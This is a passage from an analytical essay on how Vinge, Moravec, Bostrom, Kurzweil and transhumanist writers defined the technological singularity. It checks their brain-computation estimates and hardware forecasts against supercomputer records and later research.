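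Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak kind and that the strong kind was a better guide. He suggested that a central feature of strongly superhuman minds would be the ability to communicate at many different rates, including some far higher than speech. Pieces of a self might be copied and merged. An engineer with access to the machine could observe such features more easily than depth of insight, but they do not prove that a mind has deep insight, since two dim minds might merge into one that was still dim.

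### One word for several events

In a *Wired* interview of 1995, preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Vinge called his vision "very narrow". It says only that if people make machines as smart as themselves, someone will soon make smarter ones, and that this will be the end of the human era. He then explained that he used the word "singularity" because everything beyond that point is completely unknowable. Even this short version contains a cause, a historical change and a limit on knowledge. The 1993 essay also describes a process:

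| Sense | In the essay | What would show that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The creation of minds greater than ours | One such mind exists |
| Process | "An exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" | Each generation of minds produces the next one sooner |
| Limit on prediction | "A point where our models must be discarded" | Forecasting methods that used to work fail badly |
| End of an era | The beginning of "the Post-Human era" | People no longer determine the course of events |

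Vinge expected all of this to happen at nearly the same time. He wrote that "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the precipitating event, we would be in the Post-Human era. If everything happens within a few weeks, the events don't need separate terms and dates.

In his 2003 notes, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. By 2005 he described a soft takeoff as taking years, and added that people might dispute exactly when it began and ended. If the first superhuman mind appeared in 2028 but people remained in charge until 2090, Vinge's forecast would have the cause of the end of the human era right but the date about sixty years too early.

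The events might also happen separately. A superhuman mind might not lead to runaway improvement if it cost too much to run or found its own design too hard to improve. The future might also become unpredictable without superhuman minds. The SF Encyclopedia reports the view that past cultures could not have predicted our networked, data-filled lives, and that some version of the singularity has therefore already happened.

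Vinge would have rejected that version. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", he wrote, and without it we would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By this definition, a world with cheap energy, cures for most diseases and astonishing gadgets would not have had a singularity if ordinary human minds were still the most intelligent in it. The passage is the clearest statement of his definition, and it puts the cause, superhuman intelligence, ahead of the other senses of the term.

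Later in the same essay, however, he called the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity. He probably saw no conflict between the two statements, because he thought superhuman minds would cause the runaway. But if a superhuman machine never managed to build a better one, the singularity would have happened only under the first statement.

Other writers had already begun to use the word for something else. In Marc Stiegler's 1989 *Analog* story, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, the singularity comes when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. The quoted passage credits Vinge with the idea but does not mention superhuman minds. Vinge's glut of technical riches might well count as a singularity by the story's definition.

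### A PhD with a workstation

The interface route is a problem for Vinge's definition because he never said how intimate an interface has to be. He wrote that every improvement in our access to information is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. He thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation "could probably max any written intelligence test in existence". If top marks on every written intelligence test make an entity superhuman, the event had already happened by 1993, twelve years before his range began, without ending the human era.

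The network route has the same problem. Vinge thought that computer systems would break under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, a network of online discussion groups where administrators helped each other. In a September 2005 talk, he called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". He was recommending wide access to IA, not defining the singularity, but if collective wisdom counts, greater-than-human intelligence is much older than computers. Requiring a network to "wake up" may not solve the problem. In his 2003 notes, Vinge asked whether such a compound creature would be self-aware, and whether self-awareness is perhaps necessary for intelligence only within a limited range of sizes.

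One way to repair the definition is to require that a superhuman intelligence surpass humans across a broad range of abilities. By 2007 Vinge was describing creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A physicist with a workstation calculates far better than one without, but probably writes no better poetry, so the physicist and workstation together wouldn't count as superhuman. Vinge's later description is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, although Vinge still allowed that people might become such creatures themselves. Under this broader requirement, intelligence amplification (IA) looks much less like the easier route to superhuman intelligence, because a search engine or a chess program improves only some of a person's abilities.

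Another way is to count a team as superhuman only if it starts a runaway. People in 1993 already used computers to design better computers, and Vinge's essay mentions computer-aided design among the tools that had relieved them of drudgery. That feedback had contributed to the steady hardware trend without causing a singularity. In a runaway, the time computing power takes to double would shrink, for example from eighteen months to twelve, then to eight. These intervals are much easier to measure than intelligence. However, this test makes the runaway the defining feature, so a single superhuman mind would no longer be enough.

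Requiring breadth is the better fix, because it keeps superhumanity as the essence of the singularity and excludes the workstation. Vinge did not include this requirement in his 1993 definition, however, so a reader who wants to argue that the singularity came early can find support in the essay.

### What would count against it

Vinge also imagined the signs we should expect if the singularity was not coming. In the early 2000s, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off, because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed for further improvements. We would have some very powerful computers but be unable to improve them. Digital signal processing might be superb, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

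Anyone can plot the hardware curve, which makes it a good test in one respect. But steady growth would not show that the singularity was coming, since the software might still be missing. A levelling off would damage the forecast if computers were still far weaker than brains, but much less if they had already overtaken them.

Vinge cited two critics of machine intelligence, Roger Penrose and John Searle, and wrote that if either was right we might never see a singularity. Penrose denied that a computer could do everything a human mathematician does, which would limit what machines could achieve. Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, however well the machine behaves. Even if he is right about every computer ever built, an unconscious machine might still design a better one, and that machine a better one again, leading to runaway improvement. Nobody can plot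 whether a machine has woken up, and if "waking up" means becoming conscious, its absence would not show that the singularity had failed to happen.

Vinge also described signs that the singularity was approaching. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs until true technological unemployment arrived, and he expected radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. He said that his ideas took decades to spread when he began writing but that the delay now seemed more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination as he got old. These changes could also happen if no machine ever surpassed humans, so they are only weak evidence for the forecast. He thought the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it.

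In 2003 Vinge wrote that his original discussion had missed the strongest argument against the singularity, that people might build the hardware but never manage to organise it. He summarised this in a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. On a scale where today's computer scores a million, a computer a million times better would run software only twice as effective. He recommended watching how people fared with large software projects and with methods borrowed from biology.

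Vinge's later talks describe the symptoms in more detail. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, listed bloated programs that brought less and less benefit and enormous project failures, in a scenario called "Legacy Software Forever". He expected some simple hardware, such as memory, to keep improving while other kinds levelled off. In the 2007 version, software failures come first and reduce demand for better computers, so hardware progress stops even though no physical barrier is evident. Software failures would therefore be the earlier warning, and failed projects can at least be counted. But large projects have always failed fairly often, so only a worsening trend would be evidence.

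Vinge pictured this world in 2040, ten years after his predicted range ended, with elderly nerds wandering around old people's homes and asking where the singularity is.

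## Human-level AI defined by computing power, 1988 to 1999

Vinge's dates depended on how soon computers would match the raw power of the brain, and he quoted an estimate of this from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, Moravec, Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each expressed "human-level" as a number of operations per second and worked out when computers would reach it. The brain's equivalent in operations per second was hard to estimate, and their figures ranged from 10^13 to more than 10^17, so their dates differed too.

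### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain from that needed to match the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because roboticists had already written programs that did a similar job. Each of the optic nerve's million fibres reports edges or movements in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a program that matched the retina would need 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or 10^9, instructions per second. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10^14 instructions per second.

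This method doesn't require anyone to know how neurons work. In a reader's comment that the journal printed with Moravec's paper, Paul Hughes objected that structures inside each neuron might also compute. Moravec replied that he had measured what the retina as a whole achieves, so his figure already included any such contribution. That is a good defence of the first step, but the second is much harder to defend, because it assumes that a gram of brain does about as much computing as a gram of retina. Anders Sandberg, another reader, pointed out that the retina is flat, regular and highly optimised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do far more computing. Moravec thought the estimate could be too high or too low. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he called the step "a risky extrapolation" that would have to be used until there was something better.

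The result also depends on whether one measures size by neuron count or by volume. Sandberg preferred to count neurons, and estimated that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. This smaller ratio gives a smaller brain estimate, 10^12 to 10^13, so Sandberg must have slipped when he concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small. Moravec had also counted neurons in *Mind Children* (1988), and arrived at 10^13. He later switched to volume, which raised the requirement tenfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he explains that he switched because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

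His first estimate, in the early 1970s, had been even lower, at 10^12. In the late 1970s, his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* put the gap between computers and brains at a factor of a million, which he thought engineers could close in ten years. About twenty years later, he described the personal computers of 1999 as a million times too weak. Computers had improved enormously, but he had raised the requirement a hundredfold and was now considering cheap desktop computers instead of mainframes.

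Moravec thought computer chess supported his estimate of the human brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, or one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain were equivalent to 10^17 instructions per second, his efficiency would be about one in 30,000, which might seem plausible too, since the brain did not evolve to play chess.

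### A brain for a thousand dollars

Moravec's milestone depended on price as well as computing power. In 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of his figure, and he expected their successors to exceed it in about a decade. But he did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because a supercomputer cost tens of millions of dollars and there was little point in spending that on an imitation person when millions of "inexpensive original-model humans" were available. Humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. The price condition therefore delayed his date by roughly fifteen to twenty years.

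"The 2020s" is a fair reading of the data in Moravec's paper as long as computing did not go back to its older, slower pace. The last entry is a personal computer of 1997 that delivered 119 million instructions per second for each thousand dollars of its price. Reaching 10^14 from there takes just under twenty doublings. If computing per dollar doubles every twelve months, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, a thousand-dollar computer matches the brain in about 2017. If it doubles every eighteen months, as in the 1980s, this happens in about 2027, and if it doubles every two years, as was normal before then, in about 2036.

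Kurzweil made a similar forecast in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied the brain's 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to match this by about 2019. His estimate was 200 times Moravec's, but he expected computers to match the brain slightly sooner. To reach Kurzweil's figure from Moravec's 1997 computer, computing per dollar would have had to double more than once every ten months for twenty-two years. Kurzweil later used similar hardware forecasts in predicting a singularity in 2045.

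### What Bostrom meant by superintelligence

Bostrom used Moravec's figure as one of his two estimates, but his paper was about superintelligence, which is more ambitious than human-level AI. A superintelligence must far outdo the best human brains in "practically every field", from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. It could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or cultured brain tissue. This definition is slightly looser than Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, because the word "practically" allows for a minor field in which the machine does not excel.

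Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because a single brain outperforms them at many things, such as conversation. Bostrom (1997), an early version of the paper, gives essentially the same definition without this exclusion. The exclusion was worth adding because a reader could otherwise argue that large research institutes had been superintelligent for decades, much as Vinge's network route allowed the whole of humanity to qualify.

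The two reasons don't always lead to the same conclusion, however. Suppose a laboratory runs ten thousand copies of a program, each as able as a good scientist, and uses one copy to talk with people. Together, the copies can hold a conversation and do more science than any person. To decide whether they are a superintelligence, we need to know whether they form one intellect or something more like a company. Bostrom allowed networked computers to count but did not specify how closely they must be connected.

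Bostrom calculated when hardware could match one human brain, not when superintelligence in this sense would arrive. To reach superintelligence, somebody would still have to write software that makes the hardware as intelligent as a person, and the resulting AI would then have to improve until it was much smarter than the best people. Bostrom expected the second step to be quick, partly for Good's reason that AIs would help to build better ones, and partly because engineers could copy a skill from one machine to another without training the second. Even with no further work on software, faster processors would speed up the AI's thinking, and after a few doublings in speed this would produce what he called weak superintelligence, which is much the same as Vinge's weak superhumanity.

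It is doubtful whether weak superintelligence meets his own definition. A person of average tact who could think for an hour before every reply would say fewer foolish things, but probably wouldn't become much wiser than the wisest people alive. If only strong superintelligence counts, better hardware alone does not make a human-level machine superintelligent.

### Working out the dates

Bostrom based his upper estimate on the number of signals in the brain. He took 10^11 neurons, each with 5,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons), and assumed that each synapse carries 100 signals a second, each containing 5 bits. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher, but that it might be much lower because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to stand out from the noise. His lower estimate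 was Moravec's 10^14.

The estimate of 10^17 is for a machine that simulates every neuron in a simplified form, while the estimate of 10^14 is for one that replaces groups of about a thousand neurons with efficient programs that do the same job. Bostrom pointed out that if people could learn to write those programs only by studying a complete artificial brain, they could not reduce the computing needed until human-level AI already existed. The first machine might then need the larger amount of computing, even if the second needed only a thousandth of it.

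He took the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 as his baseline, at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the required speed to this baseline. He gave the usual doubling time for computer speed under Moore's law as eighteen months, and the doubling time in the most recent data as twelve months.

| Operations per second | Doublings needed | Year at 12 months each | Year at 18 months each | Years given by Bostrom |
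|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2015 and 2024 |

His years for the upper estimate fit the unrounded figure, so he seems to have rounded the number in his text but not in his calculation. The 2008 in the first row is a year later than the arithmetic gives. These small differences show how sensitive the method is. A factor of 2.5, trivial in an estimate of the brain's computing power, moves the date by one or two years.

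With the rounded figures, the calculated dates run from 2004 to 2022. Raising the requirement from 10^14 to 10^17 adds ten doublings, which take ten years with a doubling time of twelve months and fifteen years with one of eighteen months. Changing the doubling time from twelve months to eighteen adds three years at the lower requirement and eight at the higher. The choice of what counts as matching a brain therefore accounts for ten to fifteen of the eighteen years, depending on the doubling time, so most of the uncertainty would have remained even with a perfect forecast of computer speeds.

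A stricter standard for matching a brain would make the dates even later. Bostrom acknowledged that tracking the timing of signals to a thousandth of a second would multiply his upper estimate by ten and delay the dates by three to five years, although he thought his other assumptions were generous enough to make up for it. In a 2005 postscript, he discussed Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate brain tissue in fine biological detail. Simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. Starting from the supercomputer record he quoted at the time, supercomputers would reach this speed in about 2022 or 2030, given the same two doubling times.

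Bostrom also thought that Moore's law, the trend he was extrapolating, probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, or about 2012. Both of his dates for the upper estimate fall after that, so they extend the trend further than he considered reliable.

### What the supercomputers did

TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, provides a check on these dates. It measures floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with many digits), while Moravec counted computer instructions and Bostrom counted bits. The comparison is therefore rough, but a factor of two or three hardly matters here.

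Network Computing's *Top Supercomputers Revealed* (2005) reports that IBM's BlueGene/L ran at 70.72 teraflops, or about 0.7 × 10^14 operations per second, in the TOP500 list of November 2004. TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) lists the same machine, by then twice the size, at 136.8 teraflops, so it passed 10^14 early in Bostrom's range of 2004 to 2008. The first machine on the list above 10^17 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 122.3 petaflops (1.2 × 10^17) in TOP500's *June 2018* (2018), within Bostrom's range of 2015 to 2024. From his baseline, the top speed had doubled about every 14 months up to BlueGene/L's result and about every 15 months up to Summit's, about midway between the two rates he had used.

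This is a remarkably good twenty-year forecast of hardware. *Mind Children* also did well. It predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and Moravec reports that Virginia Tech passed that speed in 2004 by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Some shorter-range predictions were less accurate. In August 2000 Bostrom wrote that IBM's next machine, Blue Gene, would exceed 10^15 operations per second and should be ready around 2005. TOP500's *Highlights* (2005) lists BlueGene/L at 2.8 × 10^14 in November 2005, the world record at the time.

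Journalists soon began using the brain as a unit of speed. eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* reported that BlueGene/L was nearly three times as fast as the average human brain. This is correct if a brain performs 10^14 operations per second, but by Bostrom's upper estimate, BlueGene/L was about 1/360 as fast as a brain.

Later research has not settled which figure is right. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 floating-point operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed. All the figures from the 1980s and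 1990s fall within his plausible range or very close to its upper end.

The agreement offers limited reassurance because Carlsmith's range spans a factor of ten thousand. The estimate could also be far higher, depending on how much detail about neurons matters. If each neuron is about as simple as a unit in an artificial neural network, Carlsmith estimates that calculating when all the neurons fire takes about 10^13 operations per second. Using a classic set of equations for the electrical behaviour of nerve cells raises this to about 10^17, and using a recent, much more elaborate model raises it to about 10^21. He thought even the classic equations include more detail than necessary, but neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He gave less weight to Moravec's method, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

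The forecasts about cheap machines had mixed results. In 2020, according to Carlsmith, a V100, a chip widely used for AI, performed about 10^14 operations per second and cost about $10,000. A thousand dollars therefore bought about 10^13 operations per second, one 2,000th of what Kurzweil had expected by 2019. Consumer chips offered more speed for the money, but not 2,000 times more. Moravec's requirement was only ten times what $1,000 bought, and his forecast ran to the end of the decade.

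Price also affects the supercomputer dates, because governments had begun to spend more on each machine. In 2000 Bostrom recommended that forecasters track how much computing a fixed sum buys, and suggested $100 million. Carlsmith puts Japan's Fugaku supercomputer at 4 × 10^17 operations per second for about $1 billion, so $100 million bought 4 × 10^16, still short of Bostrom's upper estimate. The same money bought 10^18 if spent on V100 chips. The two figures are not directly comparable, because bare chips are not a working supercomputer, their quoted speed is for less precise arithmetic, and Fugaku's price includes years of development. Whether the hardware milestone had been reached by 2020 therefore depends on which measure is used.

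By November 2026 at least 27 supercomputers had passed 10^17, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), and the fastest, China's LineShine, ran at 2.2 × 10^18. The Top500 ranking now omits much of the world's computing power because it doesn't include the largest AI data centres. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an estimate that the two biggest hold the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s. The H100, a newer AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so the two sites together come to about 2 × 10^21, more than the level Carlsmith thought a brain was very unlikely to need.

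### The missing program

BlueGene/L, a supercomputer at a nuclear weapons laboratory, reached 10^14 operations per second in 2005. It would count as human-level AI if that speed were the only requirement. But it had no software that could reproduce human intelligence, so reaching the threshold showed at most that computing power was no longer an obstacle.

Moravec and Bostrom both knew this, and both gave reasons why software would follow. Moravec argued from history. The computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times as powerful, so AI had "marked time". When researchers got faster machines in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across country. He concluded that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

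In the published comments, the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec why, if computing power sets the pace of AI progress, not dismiss most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a small model. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. If their employer dismissed half of them and spent the savings on computers for the rest, the remaining researchers would have enough in year 19. Ten researchers with a supercomputer each would have enough in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error in time.

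If, as that reply implies, ten people could not do the work in fourteen years, then AI needs a certain amount of research as well as computing, and Moravec had estimated only the computing. Hanson pointed out that the model did not specify how many trials the work would take. He added that if adding researchers never made them less efficient, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

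Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knows, where progress need not follow the speed of computers. Moravec thought the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" by imitating only conscious reasoning, when most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both huge computing power and huge stores of knowledge. But this does not explain how a faster computer would acquire that knowledge.

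Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, recalled that the "fifth generation" AI project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but had produced little. He thought speed and the right structure were both necessary. Moravec replied that scale mattered more than most of the field believed. He pointed out that no mouse achieves human intelligence, though its brain is only a thousand times smaller than a human's, while computers had been a hundred million times too weak. His comparison shows that too little computing power guarantees failure, but it does not refute Duch's point that ample computing power is not enough for success.

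Bostrom had a more specific plan for the software: to copy the brain's methods of learning. Experiments suggested that the cortex is flexible and fairly uniform. In newborn ferrets, for instance, the part that normally handles hearing could learn to process vision. He inferred that the brain might use only a few learning rules, with much less built-in structure than one might fear, and offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, or by 2012. His general expectation that machines would learn, rather than have their knowledge entered by hand, has held up well. He was wrong about the method, though. He thought that backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections according to its errors, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons, but companies now use it to train the largest AI models.

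The early estimates also left out the computing needed for training, which is far more than a system needs to run. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition program that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. If training an artificial mind likewise took a billion times as much computing as one second of its thought, a computer just fast enough to run the mind at human speed would need about thirty-two years to train it. Computers may therefore be able to run a human-level program well before anyone can afford the computing to train one.

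In a 2000 postscript, Bostrom reported that hardware was slightly ahead of schedule and that software progress was harder to quantify. By October 2005 supercomputers had passed Moravec's estimate, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he returned to the paper's first sentence, which introduced "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the century. He explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had not meant to deny that there was a case against. He put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

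## The singularity as an explosion of nanotechnology, biotechnology and computing, 1986 to 2005

Moravec and Bostrom tried to forecast dates for advances in one technology, the computer. Other writers of the same period expected several technologies to advance together and speed one another up. They called the resulting burst of change a "singularity", and some of them did not require it to include a mind that surpassed the human mind.

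### Drexler's assemblers

Much of this broader meaning goes back to Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced the public to molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects atom by atom with molecular machines. Drexler started from the molecular machines in living cells, which are mostly made of protein and do useful work despite being lumpy and unusually flexible. He wanted to go further with the "assembler", a microscopic device that would bond atoms in whatever pattern its instructions specified. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle compare these instructions to the messenger RNA that guides a ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins.

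An assembler could also build another assembler. If a desktop factory copied itself in ten hours, and every copy did the same, one factory would become more than a million in under nine days, as long as energy and raw materials lasted. Drexler imagined medical robots that would clear blocked capillaries, and a chip the size of a sugar cube that would hold the Library of Congress.

He also expected computers to take over much of engineering. Automated engineering systems would help people design assemblers, and assemblers would build much faster computers. The engineering systems would then run on those computers and design better assemblers sooner. He thought this would require only "technical AI", his term for AI that solves problems about the physical world but might be hopeless at conversation. The loop resembles the narrower version of Good's argument, in which a machine need only be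 good at designing machines, but it adds a quick way to manufacture each new design.

Compute! (1987), a magazine for home computer users, presented superhuman thinking as only one of several coming changes. It warned of a time when "anything can be built for free", artificial thinking is too deep and fast for us to fathom, and invisible machines can transform a solar system in days. The Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* similarly describes the book's theme as "a web of emerging revolutionary technologies". Drexler co-founded the institute in 1986 to promote that theme.

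### What the transhumanists meant

The Extropians were a transhumanist circle that formed around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow created in 1988. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* bases their definition of the singularity on a feedback loop. For example, agriculture supports a larger population, which puts more brains to work, so the next discovery comes sooner. Technological progress should slow as it approaches fundamental limits such as the speed of light, so at some time it will be faster than ever before or after. The Extropians called that time the singularity because it happens only once.

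Under this definition, the singularity is almost certain to happen, because any rate that rises and later falls has a maximum. But it would be hard to notice, because the peak might be unremarkable and nobody can tell that progress has peaked until it has slowed for some time. If progress turned out to have been fastest in 1969, the singularity would already have happened without any thinking machines.

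The FAQ gives 2035 as the most common guess for the "near edge" of the singularity and supports it with a calculation from 1998. A brain has 10^11 neurons, each with 1,000 synapses that fire up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10^17 bits per second. For the cost of hiring one engineer, a firm could buy about a hundred personal computers with a combined rate of 2 × 10^12 bits per second, about 1/50,000 of the brain's. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, sixteen doublings close the gap in thirty-two years, which gives 2030 rather than 2035.

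The calculation also dates the start of a rapid rise, when computers would begin to add substantially to the world's total brainpower. The definition instead places the singularity at the moment of fastest progress, which could come decades or centuries later.

Anders Sandberg, the transhumanist who had questioned Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, admitted on his website that the singularity had "no clear definition". He wrote that people usually meant a future time when society, science and the economy would change too fast for us to imagine the result, and humanity would become posthumanity. He gave the Extropian FAQ's definition as an alternative. Above both definitions, he placed a joke entry from another glossary, which called the singularity "the Techno-Rapture" and a black hole in the Extropian worldview.

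On the Extropians' mailing list, Sandberg (2001) quoted a more detailed definition from his own glossary. The singularity is a point or short period when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously", so that we cannot reliably conceive of anything beyond it. Nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI and "perhaps uploading" would power the acceleration. Uploading means copying a mind into a computer, for example by replacing the brain's neurons one at a time with tiny computers that behave the same way.

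This wording doesn't make clear whether all the technologies have to contribute. If AI alone produced the acceleration, most readers would probably still call it the singularity. Nanotechnology alone might also be enough, in which case the definition doesn't require superhuman minds. The condition about what we can conceive doesn't resolve this, because people differ in imagination and nobody has specified how much they must fail to foresee.

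Other definitions from these years kept some of Sandberg's conditions and dropped others. In *What is the Singularity?*, Smart (2001) defined it as the time when technological change becomes "effectively instantaneous" from the perspective of present-day people. He expected this between 2021 and 2141, and disagreed with those who thought that later events must be incomprehensible. By contrast, the website Nanotechnology Now defined the singularity as the stage at which we can no longer predict the ramifications of technology. Extremely fast but fairly predictable change would therefore meet Smart's definition but not the website's.

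Damien Broderick, an Australian scholar, named his book *The Spike* (1997, new edition 2001) after the shape of the graph. Ray Kurzweil later summarised it as a study of how an extreme phase of accelerating technology would affect everything within several decades. Here too, the singularity is the acceleration itself, and superhuman AI is one of its causes or effects.

### The links in the loop

If computers designed molecules, molecular machines built better computers, and biotechnology improved the brains of the people directing the work, each technology would speed up the others. By 2005 there was good evidence for some of these links and almost none for others.

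Computers had begun to design molecules, but not molecular machines. In 1991 the Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* observed that mechanical engineers did not design molecules and that molecular scientists seldom designed machines. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* concluded that neither heat nor quantum effects would stop molecular machines from working. This was an argument that the machines could exist, not a method for making them. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington used a computer to design a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and the real molecule folded almost exactly as predicted. This was a success for the first part of the loop, though the protein had no function.

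The link from nanotechnology to computers is easy to confuse with ordinary progress in chips. Manufacturers had been making smaller and better components for decades, but by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, not by using assemblers. Researchers at IBM had spelled out the company's name in individual xenon atoms, which showed that people could position atoms precisely under special conditions. Nobody had built an assembler that could make a computer or another assembler. The steady improvement of chips was good evidence that small components are useful, but not that assemblers were on the way.

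Computing had clearly helped biology. Kurzweil cites biochemists who doubted in 1990 that anyone could sequence the human genome in fifteen years, since they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. If the amount sequenced doubles every year, the whole genome takes a little over thirteen years, and *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* notes that researchers finished in 2003. Kurzweil's comparison of HIV and SARS is a much weaker example. He claimed that HIV had taken fourteen years to sequence and SARS only 31 days, but researchers published the HIV sequence in 1985, two years after they first isolated the virus.

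The last link, from biotechnology to better brains, had the least support. Some patients had brain implants that doctors could load with new software from outside the body, but these devices treated illnesses and did not improve anyone's engineering ability. Genetic improvement would be slow, because a child born with better genes for engineering would need about twenty years to grow up and train. If computing power doubled every year, it would increase about a millionfold in that time.

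According to the Extropian FAQ, a self-replicating machine would have dramatic economic effects even if it could make only 99% of its own parts. If people had to supply only the remaining 1%, the same human effort would produce a hundred times as many machines. But the number of machines could not keep doubling unless the supply of those remaining parts doubled too, so that supply would eventually limit how fast the number could grow.

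Funding was another obstacle. The FAQ credits Tim May with the point that investors will not pay for the next step unless someone finds profitable uses, or "oases of profitability", for the intermediate ones. Each new generation of chips sold well, but a partly developed assembler is hard to sell. The FAQ's answer on nanotechnology, written in the 1990s, suggested that full molecular nanotechnology might take as little as ten years, though its author guessed twenty or twenty-five. All of these periods have passed without a working assembler.

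The process could continue even if one technology stalled. AI that designs better AI could accelerate without biotechnology, and assemblers that build assemblers could multiply without superhuman AI. The transhumanist definitions can be read as requiring any one of these loops or as requiring every technology to take part. A forecaster who thinks any one loop is enough should be more confident that a singularity will happen than one who thinks every technology is needed.

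### Kurzweil's three revolutions

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) gave the best-known definition of the singularity in the broad sense, as a future period in which "the pace of technological change will be so rapid, its impact so deep" that it irreversibly transforms human life. This definition is so broad that someone born in 1850 who lived to see antibiotics, aeroplanes and nuclear weapons might have applied it to the twentieth century.

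In his questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil was more specific. He called machines that match and then far exceed human intelligence "just the precursor". He predicted that they would improve their own design in ever faster cycles until technical progress became too fast for people without enhancements to follow, and "that will mark the Singularity". He expected machines to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s but dated the singularity to 2045. Vinge's definition required only the creation of greater-than-human minds, so on Kurzweil's timetable Vinge's singularity would come about fifteen years before Kurzweil's.

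Kurzweil organised the change into three overlapping revolutions, under the initials GNR:

- Genetics, or biotechnology, would peak in the 2010s, when we would overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing.
- Nanotechnology would mature in the 2020s. Cheap table-top devices would make almost any product, and robots the size of blood cells, or "nanobots", would repair the body from inside.
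- Robotics, by which he meant human-level AI rather than robot bodies, would arrive by the end of the 2020s.

These forecasts are much easier to check than the definition. Medicine improved in the 2010s but did not eliminate heart disease, cancer or ageing. As of October 2026, with a little over three years of the 2020s left, nobody was selling a table-top device that could make almost anything.

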